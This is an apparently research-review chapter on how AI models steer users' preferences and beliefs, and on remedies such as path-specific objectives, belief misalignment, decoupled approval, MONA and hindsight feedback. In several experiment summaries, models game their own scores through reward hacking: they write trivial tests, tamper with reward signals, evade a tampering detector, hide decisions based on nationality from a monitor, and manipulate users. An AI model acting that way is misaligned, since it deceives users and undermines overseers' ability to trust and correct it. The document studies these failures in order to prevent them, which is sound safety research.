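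Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to limit how much a recommender changes its users' preferences. They train a model on records of what past recommenders showed people and what those people chose, so that it can estimate a user's preferences and predict how a new recommender would change them. They then compare the predicted preferences with two "safe" alternatives: the user's initial preferences and the *natural preference shift*, which they approximate by simulating a recommender that chooses at random.

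The training objective adds three scores for the same recommendations:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t^{\pi} \;+\; \nu_1\,(x_t \cdot u_0) \;+\; \nu_2\,(x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{rnd}})\right]$$

$x_t$ is the item the user picks. Items and preferences are lists of numbers, and their dot product measures how engaging the item is for someone with those preferences. The first score measures how engaging the item is for the user as the recommender $\pi$ has made them, $u_t^{\pi}$. The other two measure how engaging the same item would be for the user as they were at the start, $u_0$, and as they would have become with random recommendations, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much these two safe alternatives count. In the experiments, all three scores counted equally.

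The table gives totals over a simulated user's history. "Next step" means the recommender optimised only its immediate score, and "long horizon" means it also counted later scores.

| Recommender | Engagement of the actual user | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, next step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Ordinary, long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
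| Penalised, next step | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Penalised, long horizon | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender had the most engaged users, but the items it showed would have had little or no appeal to the same people without its influence. The penalty kept users' preferences much closer to both baselines. The researchers describe the loss of engagement as slight, although engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Some loss is to be expected, since part of the original engagement came from changing the users.

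This objective discourages influence less strictly than a path-specific one. The first score still depends on the user as they are after the recommender's influence, so the recommender can still gain by changing them. The other two scores only reduce that gain, and a large enough increase in engagement could outweigh them.

The evidence also comes only from simulated users, and the researchers deliberately built an incentive to manipulate into the simulation. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting users towards those preferences.

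### A baseline that nobody observes

In a real conversation, the user reacts to the one reply they receive, so how they would have reacted to the default reply remains unknown. Showing different replies to different people can reveal the average effect of a misleading claim, but computing a path-specific score requires a person who has received one reply and still has the standards that another would have left them with. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that experiments generally cannot identify these effects beyond a single step. In a simulation, a developer can identify them by running both versions with the same chance events and combining them.

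The scores are then only as good as the simulator. The 2022 recommender study gives a sense of the errors, because the researchers knew the true preferences of their simulated users and could compare them with the learned model's estimates. These recommenders all had a long horizon and trained on the learned model:

| Recommender | Estimated sum | True sum |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.17 | 3.36 |
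| Penalised | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The model's estimate was nearly right for the recommender that stayed close to the baselines, but more than twice the true figure for the ordinary one. It still ranked the two correctly, which was enough for training to work here. The pattern is still a concern, because a recommender that pushes users a long way takes them into states that are probably rare in past records, so the model has little data on them. A dialogue simulator with the same weakness would underestimate steering when it was strongest.

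When a language model plays a user who has just read that a summary is enough, that claim may affect the model's rating, even if the model is instructed to ignore it. Rating the second reply in a separate run that includes a description of the baseline user but omits the misleading claim would reduce this risk.

In the action-advice experiment of Williams and colleagues, a prompt gives the simulated user its decision and feelings before the second turn. A developer could replace these with the decision and feelings that would have followed a neutral first reply, then ask for the second rating. If an assistant trained on that rating stopped leaving out warnings, the original second rating had probably been rewarding the omission.

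A literature search in October 2026 found no dialogue model trained on counterfactual user states to remove steering, though one may exist. The closest work has other aims. *Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Reasoning to Optimize Persuasive Dialogue Policies* (2025) generates the conversation states that other persuasive strategies would have led to, and uses them to train a system that obtains larger predicted donations. The technique resembles step 4 of the path-specific method, but the paper uses it to make influence more effective.

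*Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026) also rewards the assistant for moving a simulated user towards a target state, and deducts points for misjudging the user's current state. The simulated user earns reward for resisting unjustified changes while remaining rational. Training against such a user might make empty persuasion less rewarding, but the assistant's reward still depends on changing the user.

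Whether simulators can predict real people's beliefs is a separate problem. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) is about predicting how people's beliefs change when a language model secretly steers them in conversation, towards harmful ends in some conditions and beneficial ends in others. A simulator for path-specific training would have to predict both that change and what the same people would have believed after a neutral reply.

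### Whose development counts as natural

Even with a perfect simulator, the developer has to choose which default to simulate. In dialogue, the default could be silence, a plain answer or whatever an older, trusted model would have written. The developer could also skip the default reply and use the user's standards at the start of the conversation. These choices lead to different rewards. If the user starts out mistakenly believing that a summary is enough, their initial standards favour a summary, but the standards they would have after a default reply that corrected them favour a full report.

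Farquhar, Carey and Everitt accept that deciding what is delicate is an ethical choice, but argue that it is easier than the alternative. A developer does not have to say which political views users should hold, only that the assistant should gain nothing by changing them. This is an advantage, though choosing a baseline brings back some of the difficulty. A random recommender is not neutral if most of the available articles take one side, and an assistant that says nothing is an odd baseline for a user who came to learn.

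The problem is clearest with teaching, which this scoring can penalize. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user wants help interpreting some data. The assistant can give a short statistics lesson, which the user rates 0.5, and then a careful analysis, which the user now appreciates and rates 0.9. Or it can skip the lesson and get 0.6 in both turns. The ordinary return is higher with the lesson (1.4) than without it (1.2). But a user who had never had the lesson would rate the careful analysis only 0.5. By that user's standards, the total with the lesson is 1.0, which is lower than the 1.2 for skipping it, even though the actual user gave up those standards for good reasons.

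The developer could update the baseline at every turn, as in the ice-cream example. After the lesson, the next reply would be scored by the educated user's present standards instead of their earlier ones. This helps with the second reply, but the assistant still gets no reward for how the lesson changed the user. The developer could instead treat statistical knowledge as robust and only tastes as delicate. That would reward the lesson, but it could also reward false claims that the user takes for knowledge.

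### Eight notions of alignment

In their 2024 analysis of changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues examined this choice more generally by comparing eight objectives that differ mainly in whose standards they use when a person changes.

| Objective | Who judges the system's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
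| Final reward | The user at the end | Rewards any change that the changed user approves of |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | Can lock in early views, and can still lead to unwanted change |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on improving that development, and can still lead to unwanted change |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, but the system must leave the user's development as it would have been | Often leaves little to do except nothing |
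| Myopic reward | The user at the present step, with later steps ignored | Allows influence that pays immediately, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set of standards that the designer considers correct | Requires that judgement, and can still move the user away from those standards |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the user that could result, none of whom may do worse than with no system | Often permits only inaction |

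ParetoUD adds a tie-breaking rule to the strict standard of unambiguous desirability. Among the policies that meet the standard, it chooses one that cannot be improved for one version of the user without making another worse off.

Path-specific training corresponds to the initial reward if the baseline is the user's starting state, and to the natural shifts reward if the baseline is their development without the system. Both have a flaw, which the researchers show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He would never pursue poetry on his own, but his assistant can motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and rates every further step at −10. His original standards still favour poetry, so an assistant that follows them will push him into this life and keep him there.

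This is consistent with the proof that path-specific training removes the control incentive, because the assistant gains nothing from Derek's new dislike of poetry, which is a side effect of getting him to write. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive to influence whenever every optimal policy makes the user's standards develop differently than they would if the assistant did nothing. Path-specific training can remove the incentive under the narrower definition and still leave one under the broader definition.

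The initial reward has another problem if the user starts out in a bad state. In the conspiracy example, suppose Bob already believes the theories when the developer records his preferences. The policy that earns the most reward then keeps showing him the theories and tries to win him back if he loses interest by chance. Collecting his preferences again later may not help, because by then he may ask for more conspiracy theories.

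The researchers conclude that all eight objectives either permit undesirable influence or are too risk-averse to be practical. They support this with very small examples, which prove that each failure is possible but not that it is common. They also assume that the designer knows every version of the user's preferences and how each one arises. This assumption strengthens the conclusion, because it means that better simulators would not settle which version should count. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a general theory of whose preferences matter.

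### Comparing the user's beliefs with the truth

Some changes in a user can be judged without a baseline, because the facts decide whether the user has been misled. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, penalise an assistant for leaving its listener further from the truth than before. They call their measure *belief misalignment*:

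$$R_{\text{misalignment}} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert \phi - b^{n}\rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b^{0}\rVert_1\right)$$

The list $\phi$ gives the true answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, coded as 1 or 0. The lists $b^0$ and $b^n$ give the listener's beliefs before the conversation and after $n$ replies, as estimated by a language model. The vertical bars denote the sum of the item-by-item differences between two lists. If a house buyer starts out wrong about two features and is wrong about three after four replies from the seller, the score is $(3-2)/4 = 0.25$. If the seller instead corrects both mistakes, the score is −0.5.

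An older measure, deceptive regret, adds up how much the listener's beliefs move, regardless of direction. It therefore scores a correction like a lie, much as a penalty for departing from initial preferences does. The researchers asked 20 people to rate how deceptive 60 conversations were. Belief misalignment correlated most strongly with their ratings (0.79), followed by deceptive regret (0.74) and three measures based on individual statements (0.58 to 0.67).

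In the training experiment, a model plays a seller who tries to persuade a simulated buyer to view a house. The buyer cares about some of five features, such as a garage or a quiet neighbourhood. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 9,700 dialogue pairs. They report belief misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
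|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B before instruction tuning | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 70B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Trained to imitate a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, trained for task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, trained for low misalignment | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| PPO, trained for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The model trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 0.11 on misalignment, 77.6% lower than the instruction-tuned model's 0.49. That percentage depends partly on the scale, because the original measure can be negative and the rescaling sets where zero falls, but the drop is still large. A bigger model told to be truthful had the highest score in the table.

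Task reward fell from 0.53 to 0.40, about a quarter, though Abdulhai and colleagues say there was no significant sacrifice in task performance. Honesty may not fully explain the drop, since the KTO model trained only for task reward also ended at 0.40. Imitating filtered conversations kept the reward at 0.52 and roughly halved misalignment, so it may be the better choice for a developer who cares about both.

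The measure would also work in the report example if the developer knew that these readers needed more than a summary. STEER turns one correct belief into a false one over two replies, so its misalignment is 0.5. Subtracting this from the ordinary return leaves STEER with 0.9, while ANSWER stays at 1.0 and ASK at 1.2. Any penalty weight above 0.4 would give ASK the highest score. Unlike a frozen baseline, this measure would give a bonus to a lesson that corrected a mistake.

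By design, the assistant then has a control incentive on the user's beliefs, and the reward is safe only if the list of facts is right and the estimate of the user's beliefs is accurate. The researchers note that the measure can be too harsh when a listener misunderstands an honest statement, and too lenient when a sceptical listener does not believe a lie. A true statement can also mislead. A buyer who hears that a house has many bathrooms may assume it also has many bedrooms, and the measure would miss this if bedrooms were not on the list.

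Many changes that make users easier to please involve no false belief. An assistant could lower someone's standards by saying that they have worked hard and deserve to stop at a summary, and Bob's new taste for conspiracy theories is neither true nor false. A developer would still have to choose a baseline for standards and tastes like these.

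## Replacing user outcomes with an overseer's approval: MONA

A developer who scores replies against a counterfactual user has to simulate a person nobody can observe. *Overseer approval* avoids this by having a judge score each reply on how useful it is likely to be, before anyone knows what it led to. But the judge then has to foresee a reply's later effects, which training on whole conversations learns from users' reactions.

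### From approval-directed agents to decoupled approval

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimated rating. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win.

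The agent is therefore limited by whichever of the two is less able. Christiano accepted this because he expected errors to do less harm than they would in an agent pursuing its own goal. An overseer who rates carelessly produces a careless agent, but an agent with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from anyone who could correct it. He hoped to start with a simple agent and a human overseer and make both more capable together.

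One of his examples shows why approval needs more than two levels. An agent must decide whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses. To prevent this, the overseer would have to rate a collapse far below a detour. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have the same weakness, since a dull reply and a dangerous one can both get a thumbs-down.

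Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, built on this proposal. They begin with a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. Training on the answers might teach it to change the user's preferences so that they become easier to satisfy. The researchers' remedy separates the action the agent takes from the action the supervisor scores:

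1. The agent's policy produces two actions independently for the same situation.
2. The agent carries out one of them.
3. The supervisor scores the other.
4. Training makes the scored action more or less likely, and ignores the one the agent carried out.

Suppose that carrying out an action can add some amount $c$ to the next score, whatever that score is for. If $k$ is the scored action and $\delta(s,k)$ is its honest score in situation $s$, the average update is

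$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\right]$$

The $c$ disappears because it depends only on the action carried out, which the policy chose independently of $k$, and the gradient term averages to zero over all the actions the policy might produce.

Suppose reply A deserves a score of 0.4 and reply B deserves 0.5, but receiving A cheers users up and adds 0.3 to whatever they score next. If users score the reply they received, A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.5, so training favours A. If the assistant sends each reply half the time and users score a reply chosen independently of the one they received, both scores rise by 0.15 on average. A then gets 0.55 and B gets 0.65, so training favours B.

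This protection works only if the influence raises every score equally, which persuasion is unlikely to do. A user who has been persuaded that a summary is enough will score summaries higher and may score full drafts lower. The draft can also influence the person scoring it.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Its score passes through physical blocks, which the agent can move to make the score look higher. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded score ever differed from the true one by more than a set amount. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so it represented an overseer with very good foresight.

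| Training | Episodes with tampering (%) | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78 | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18 | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6 | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent could not alter | 6 | 14.8 |

These are averages of two training runs, and the approval rows use policy-gradient training. Most of the improvement came from optimising approval one step at a time. Agents trained this way still moved blocks they came across on the way to the apples, but they did not go looking for blocks. The researchers warn that optimising one step at a time might help less in other tasks.

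They also added a penalty from a tampering detector to ordinary training. The agent learned to get around the detector and tampered in 84% of episodes. The detector left the underlying reward in place, as did the conversation filter of Williams and colleagues.

### The MONA objective

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At step $i$, the policy $\pi$ chooses the action that maximises

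$$r^I(s_i, \pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i, \pi(s_i))$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second, $r^A$, is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the expected sum of later rewards instead. Farquhar and colleagues say a developer can combine the two terms into a single score, or leave out the approval if a short-sighted agent is good enough.

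A developer can implement MONA with existing training software. The program collects conversations as usual, cuts them into one-turn episodes, adds the overseer's approval to each turn's reward and trains on those episodes. The overseer doesn't have to score replies while the user waits. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a whole research project could produce the approval, as long as it doesn't use what happened after the action.

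Two of the paper's theoretical results show that MONA's performance depends heavily on what the overseer predicts. If approval equals the later reward that an optimal policy would collect, MONA finds a policy that is also optimal for the ordinary return. If approval equals the later reward that some expert would collect, MONA does at least as well as a perfect imitation of the expert, and can therefore produce agents that are better than their teachers.

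The first result shows a risk with user ratings. In the report example, an overseer who perfectly predicted the second rating would give ANSWER 0.4, ASK 0.9 and STEER 1.0. With the first rating added, STEER would again have the highest total, at 1.4. Training would still reward steering, even though nobody had looked at the outcome. The overseer therefore has to predict how much a reply will help the user rather than how highly the user will later rate the assistant.

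### Why the incentive to control later turns disappears

By Theorem 3.1 in *MONA*, a MONA-trained agent choosing action $a_i$ has a control incentive on the state $s_i$, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on any later state or reward. An agent trained in the ordinary way also has a control incentive on later states and rewards.

The proof uses the chain-of-arrows test for control incentives. In ordinary training, a chain leads from the action to the reward at every later step $j$:

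$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow s_{i+1} \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow s_j \rightarrow r_j$$

Under MONA, the only chains that end in a reward for $a_i$ are

$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow r^I_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow r^A_i$$

The first reply can still raise the second rating by changing the user, but training no longer counts that rating towards the first reply.

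The theorem does not cover influence on the current score. Farquhar and colleagues use $s_i$ for the situation in which the action gets its score. If the user supplies the immediate reward, $s_i$ includes the user's state while reading the reply, so flattery still earns reward. The assistant can also gain by making the overseer believe that a reply will help. But it gains nothing by winning the overseer's trust now to get higher approval for later replies.

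The theorem also does not show that a trained model will never steer its user. The model might have learned to do so in earlier training, or because steering fits the character that developers gave it. Farquhar and colleagues found that MONA could remove a learned reward hack in their grid world, Camera Dropbox, even though the starting policy always cheated. This is encouraging because developers rarely start with an untrained model, but a grid world is very different from dialogue.

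### Two experiments with language models

The two language-model experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on two-step tasks. In both, the researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning and gave the two methods the same scores at each step. Only ordinary reinforcement learning let the second step's score reinforce the first step.

In *test-driven development*, the model reads a programming problem and writes ten tests, each an input and its correct output. A fixed language model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The model then writes a program and receives a score based on the share of its own tests that the program passes, with a deduction for long code. The test score counts for only a tenth as much as the program score, so the model can gain a lot by writing tests that are correct but very easy.

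The researchers trained on 649 problems, kept another 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with 10 random seeds. Ordinary training scored higher on the measured reward, but MONA did better on high-quality tests not used in training.

One problem asked for a program that sorts a list. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model wrote the same test ten times, each with a list already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed all ten. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. The researchers confirmed that both models had tried strategies like the first model's during training, but MONA did not reinforce them.

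Easy tests lower the standard the program must meet, much as STEER lowers the user's standard in the report example. In both cases, the benefit appears in the second step.

The setup is artificial in one important way, because the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. Without these instructions, the model was too good at the problems for training to improve it. The researchers believe the instructions subtly affected what the model tried and learned.

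The *loan application* task tests whether a model follows a rule about what information it may use. The model first rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it after reading only the rewritten version. A separate model penalises any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers generated the data so that nationality always predicted the answer marked correct, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most

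$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

Across five seeds for each method, MONA reached roughly this limit and ordinary training exceeded it. The monitor almost never penalized either. The researchers then swapped the nationality in each application and left everything else unchanged, including the answer marked correct. This greatly lowered the ordinarily trained model's score but had no effect on the MONA-trained model's, so only the ordinarily trained model's decisions depended on nationality.

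In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The results were much the same, probably because the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. The difference between the two methods in this task therefore comes from cutting off later reward, and we learn little from the experiment about how good the approval has to be.

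Neither task involves a user who can be persuaded. Only a set of tests or a rewritten application changes between the steps, and programs and fixed models assign the scores. A person's beliefs last longer than a text file and are harder to inspect. The experiments support the claim that MONA stops training from reinforcing a first step for its effect on the second, which is also how training reinforces steering. They don't show that an overseer can tell good influence from bad.

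Ordinary training doesn't always find a multi-step hack, either. In a third setting, reported only in an appendix, Farquhar and colleagues had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but ended up competing, as they did with MONA. The researchers suspect that longer episodes and having both agents learn at once made training difficult.

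### An overseer who can also be convinced

In the report example, suppose an overseer reads each first reply and scores how much it will help. ANSWER gets 0.5 because the draft might suit the readers, ASK gets 0.8 because the next draft should fit them better, and STEER gets 0.1 because nothing in the conversation suggests that a summary is enough. Suppose another overseer finds the claim about summaries as convincing as the user does and gives STEER 0.9.

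| First reply | Careful overseer | With the first rating added | Convinced overseer | With the first rating added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANSWER | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| ASK | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| STEER | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Training on the careful overseer's approval alone selects ASK. If the user's first rating also counts, ASK and ANSWER tie, because the user likes getting a draft immediately. Weighting the approval slightly more than the rating puts ASK ahead. In a real system, a developer would have to choose this weight without knowing which reply was better.

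With the convinced overseer, training selects STEER whether or not the first rating counts. The later ratings no longer matter, but they aren't needed because the claim is now rewarded in its own turn. MONA has turned steering across turns into single-step reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues intend this trade because they think a single bad action is usually easier to detect than a plan spread over many actions.

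That seems plausible for STEER. An overseer can check whether the user had given any reason to think a summary would be enough, without following the rest of the conversation. It also helps if the overseer is not the user and has more time and no stake in finishing the report. An overseer gives less protection if it is a language model similar to the assistant, because the two may find the same bad arguments convincing.

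### Six ways of producing approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The methods differ mainly in how much the score depends on the results of the agent's action.

| How the overseer arrives at the score | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and asks whether the action would help | Rules out plans the overseer could not carry out |
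| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next | The prediction may be wrong |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task themselves, in an accurate simulation or in reality, and uses the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
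| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation and judges the result | The incentives are close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and calculates the same score as ordinary training | The method is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The researchers expect that predicting an action's usefulness, without seeing what the agent does next, will often be the right choice. Judging a plan is easier than making one, so an overseer can approve of things they couldn't have done themselves. The researchers describe the scores in their main experiments as this kind of approval.

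Some dialogue methods already fit into this list. In Shani and colleagues' teaching task, the judge of single replies predicted how useful each reply would be, although the researchers weren't trying to prevent manipulation. CollabLLM's simulated continuations are close to letting the agent finish the task in a simulation. Both could be called forward-looking, but only the judge's prediction doesn't depend on how the simulated user reacts.

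Reward hacking can return when a *frozen* model finishes the task and the result is used as approval, even though a frozen model no longer learns and therefore can't coordinate with the agent in training. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan application experiment, a frozen model read the rewritten application and made the decision, and the result of that decision became the approval for the rewrite. Although the agent optimised only one step, it learned to write applications that led the frozen model to make decisions that depended on nationality.

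Freezing the second model stops the agent from coordinating with its later self, but the agent can still learn how the frozen model reacts and exploit it. A separate analysis suggests the hack also begins this way in ordinary training. At first, the model's rewrites worked almost as well when a frozen model made the decision, and the hack came to rely on the model's own decisions only later.

This result is a reason not to score a dialogue reply by continuing the conversation with a frozen assistant and a simulated user. In the report example, once the simulated user believes that a summary is enough, the second rating is high no matter which model writes the summary, and the approval for STEER is high too.

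### What approval costs

An overseer can't reward a strategy whose benefits they don't foresee. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that leading players thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. In conversation, the equivalent might be an odd-looking question that gets unusually useful answers. An assistant trained on outcomes could learn to ask such a question, but an overseer would reward it only after somebody understood why it worked.

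In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a surprising move that wins is a good move. When the reward is a user's rating, a surprising strategy that scores well could be a better way to help the user or a better way to influence them. MONA gives up both kinds of strategy unless the overseer understands them.

Collecting the scores also takes more work. A developer who collects one rating per conversation needs 10,000 ratings for 10,000 conversations. Scoring every reply takes 80,000 predictions if each conversation has eight turns, and each prediction is harder to make than a satisfaction rating. Farquhar and colleagues suggest training a model on a sample of human approvals, or using an AI system as the overseer. Both save labour but create a fixed scorer whose errors the assistant can learn to exploit within a single turn.

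MONA does not fix sycophancy, which can occur in a single turn. An overseer who knows the facts may score a reply lower for agreeing with a user's false belief, but that improvement comes from having a better overseer and would also help an ordinary own-turn reward.

The size of a step matters for the same reason. A turn is the natural step in dialogue, but a long reply leaves room for an argument that gradually wins over its reader. Smaller steps would be easier to judge, and the researchers advise making steps no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. But even a short step can contain a hack. In their programming task, a model can write a program that recognises the expected tests and returns the stored answers, without having prepared for this in the first step.

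In early 2025, the MONA researchers advised against using the method to train the systems of that time. They thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did serious harm, so they recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developer didn't trust the monitor. Ordinary training against a monitor can teach a model to avoid detection, which makes the remaining failures harder to find. The researchers expected the case for MONA to strengthen as models learned hacks that people could neither detect nor correct.

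Steering a user may already be hard to detect, since the benchmarks and the judge that Williams and colleagues used often missed harmful behaviour. That could be a reason to use approval in dialogue sooner than the general advice suggests, although the same failures cast doubt on whether language models would be reliable overseers.

### Ngo's objections to myopic training

Richard Ngo, a co-author of the decoupled approval paper, argued against myopic training in 2020. Farquhar and colleagues cite him for the concern that a model trained on one step at a time may still learn to plan ahead. More broadly, he argued that myopic training makes supervision much harder, with no clear gain in safety.

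He illustrates the difficulty with an agent that sends an email. An overseer who must approve or disapprove immediately has to predict how the recipient will respond. In ordinary training, the overseer can give the email a score of zero and reward the agent later if a good reply arrives, and the algorithm automatically credits the email.

A defender of approval replied that somebody has to predict an action's results, since nobody can wait a century to score it, and that it's better not to leave the prediction to an agent whose aims we don't trust. Waiting is less of a problem for an assistant, because many conversations end within minutes. In dialogue, the reason to predict is that the assistant may have influenced the user's later reaction.

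Ngo also points out that any approval function can be rewritten as an ordinary reward. If $M(s,a)$ is the approval for action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the next state, the equivalent reward is

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

Ordinary training on $R$ has the same best policy as one-step training on $M$. Suppose, at $\gamma = 1$, that the careful overseer gives ASK 0.8 and STEER 0.1, and that the best second reply would get 0.9 after ASK and 1.0 after STEER. The first-turn rewards are then −0.1 and −0.9. Adding the second turn's approval brings the returns back to 0.8 and 0.1. Steering gains nothing from the higher approval it would bring on the second turn, because the formula already subtracts that approval from the first-turn reward.

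The defender did not dispute the mathematics but saw no reason to convert the scores. The overseer has already worked out how much each action contributes, and the conversion would force the algorithm to work it out again. The formula still shows that the protection doesn't require a discount factor of zero, as long as the reward for a reply excludes the later gains from steering. Ngo adds that the equivalence assumes the agent can't interfere with the training process.

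The two sides agreed that myopic training needn't produce a model that thinks only one step ahead. To predict whether an overseer will approve, a model may have to work out what its action would cause many steps later. For the defender, the main benefit is that small mistakes in approval are less dangerous than small mistakes in a reward. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles to collect points, which a person scoring each move would not have approved of.

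Ngo objected that if an overseer approves of actions because they should lead to more berries, the agent still learns to do whatever gets berries, including gaining power. The defender answered that the overseer would disapprove if they saw the agent seeking power. Ngo replied that a reward could penalise that too. They ultimately disagreed about whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences, as they might when following a habit or a moral rule. If they can, approval contains information that a reward for outcomes lacks.

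An overseer can judge some conversational behaviour fairly well without predicting what the user will do. For example, they can disapprove of an unsupported claim or a missing warning about medication. For teaching, they can check whether an explanation is correct and at the right level, but they still have to predict whether the student will learn from it.

Ngo doubts that most agents would discover tampering by chance, because the code that calculates a reward is hard to find and alter. He accepts that this doesn't hold when people give the feedback, because there are many ways to influence them, and an agent that happens to do so slightly will get more reward and learn to do it more. This fits the models trained by Williams and colleagues, which learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

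Ngo answers that approval has the same problem. He imagines an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, and a detailed enough prediction would contain the propaganda and might persuade the overseer. A vaguer prediction would be safer, but he thinks it would usually be too vague to train a capable agent. He allows a possible exception for agents trained to copy what the overseer would do, because nobody scores their actions by predicted consequences.

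The argument is strongest for long projects whose success depends on exact details. A clarifying question is a much easier case. An overseer doesn't need to imagine the second draft of a report word for word to see that it helps to know who will read it, so there is little predicted text that could persuade them. A course of lessons or months of emotional support lies somewhere between the question and the novel.

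The discussion also covered a compromise, in which the overseer waits until the episode is over and then approves or disapproves of each action separately. The algorithm would still optimise one step at a time, and the overseer would have more information. Ngo, who called this semi-myopia, pointed out that it makes manipulation possible again. If a series of actions has convinced the overseer that the final result is wonderful, they will approve of every action that led there. The defender agreed that an overseer worried about manipulation over a given number of actions shouldn't wait that many actions before judging.

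## Letting the judge see what happened next: hindsight feedback

An overseer who scores a reply before its effects appear can misjudge those effects, and an assistant can learn to cause the misjudgment. With *hindsight feedback*, the judge rates a reply only after seeing its real or simulated consequences, which is the opposite of MONA's remedy. In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary ratings give an assistant a reason to deceive users and that hindsight feedback removes it.

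### Why forecasts reward pleasing falsehoods

Much of an assistant's advice has no value until someone acts on it. A customer who has just asked a shop's chatbot about televisions doesn't yet know whether the one it recommended will suit them. If they rate the conversation then, the rating reflects what they expect to happen, and the chatbot has just shaped those expectations. Training on such ratings therefore favours replies that make customers too optimistic.

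Liang and colleagues express the difference with two averages:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[EU(s, z; \theta)\right] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\left[EU(s, z; \theta)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world after the conversation, such as what each television can do. The user's state of mind is $z$, their preferences are $\theta$, and $EU$ is the benefit they can expect from what they do next. The first average draws $s$ from the user's beliefs, $b$, while the second draws it from a *world model*, $P^W$, a program that simulates outcomes and doesn't need the conversation as input.

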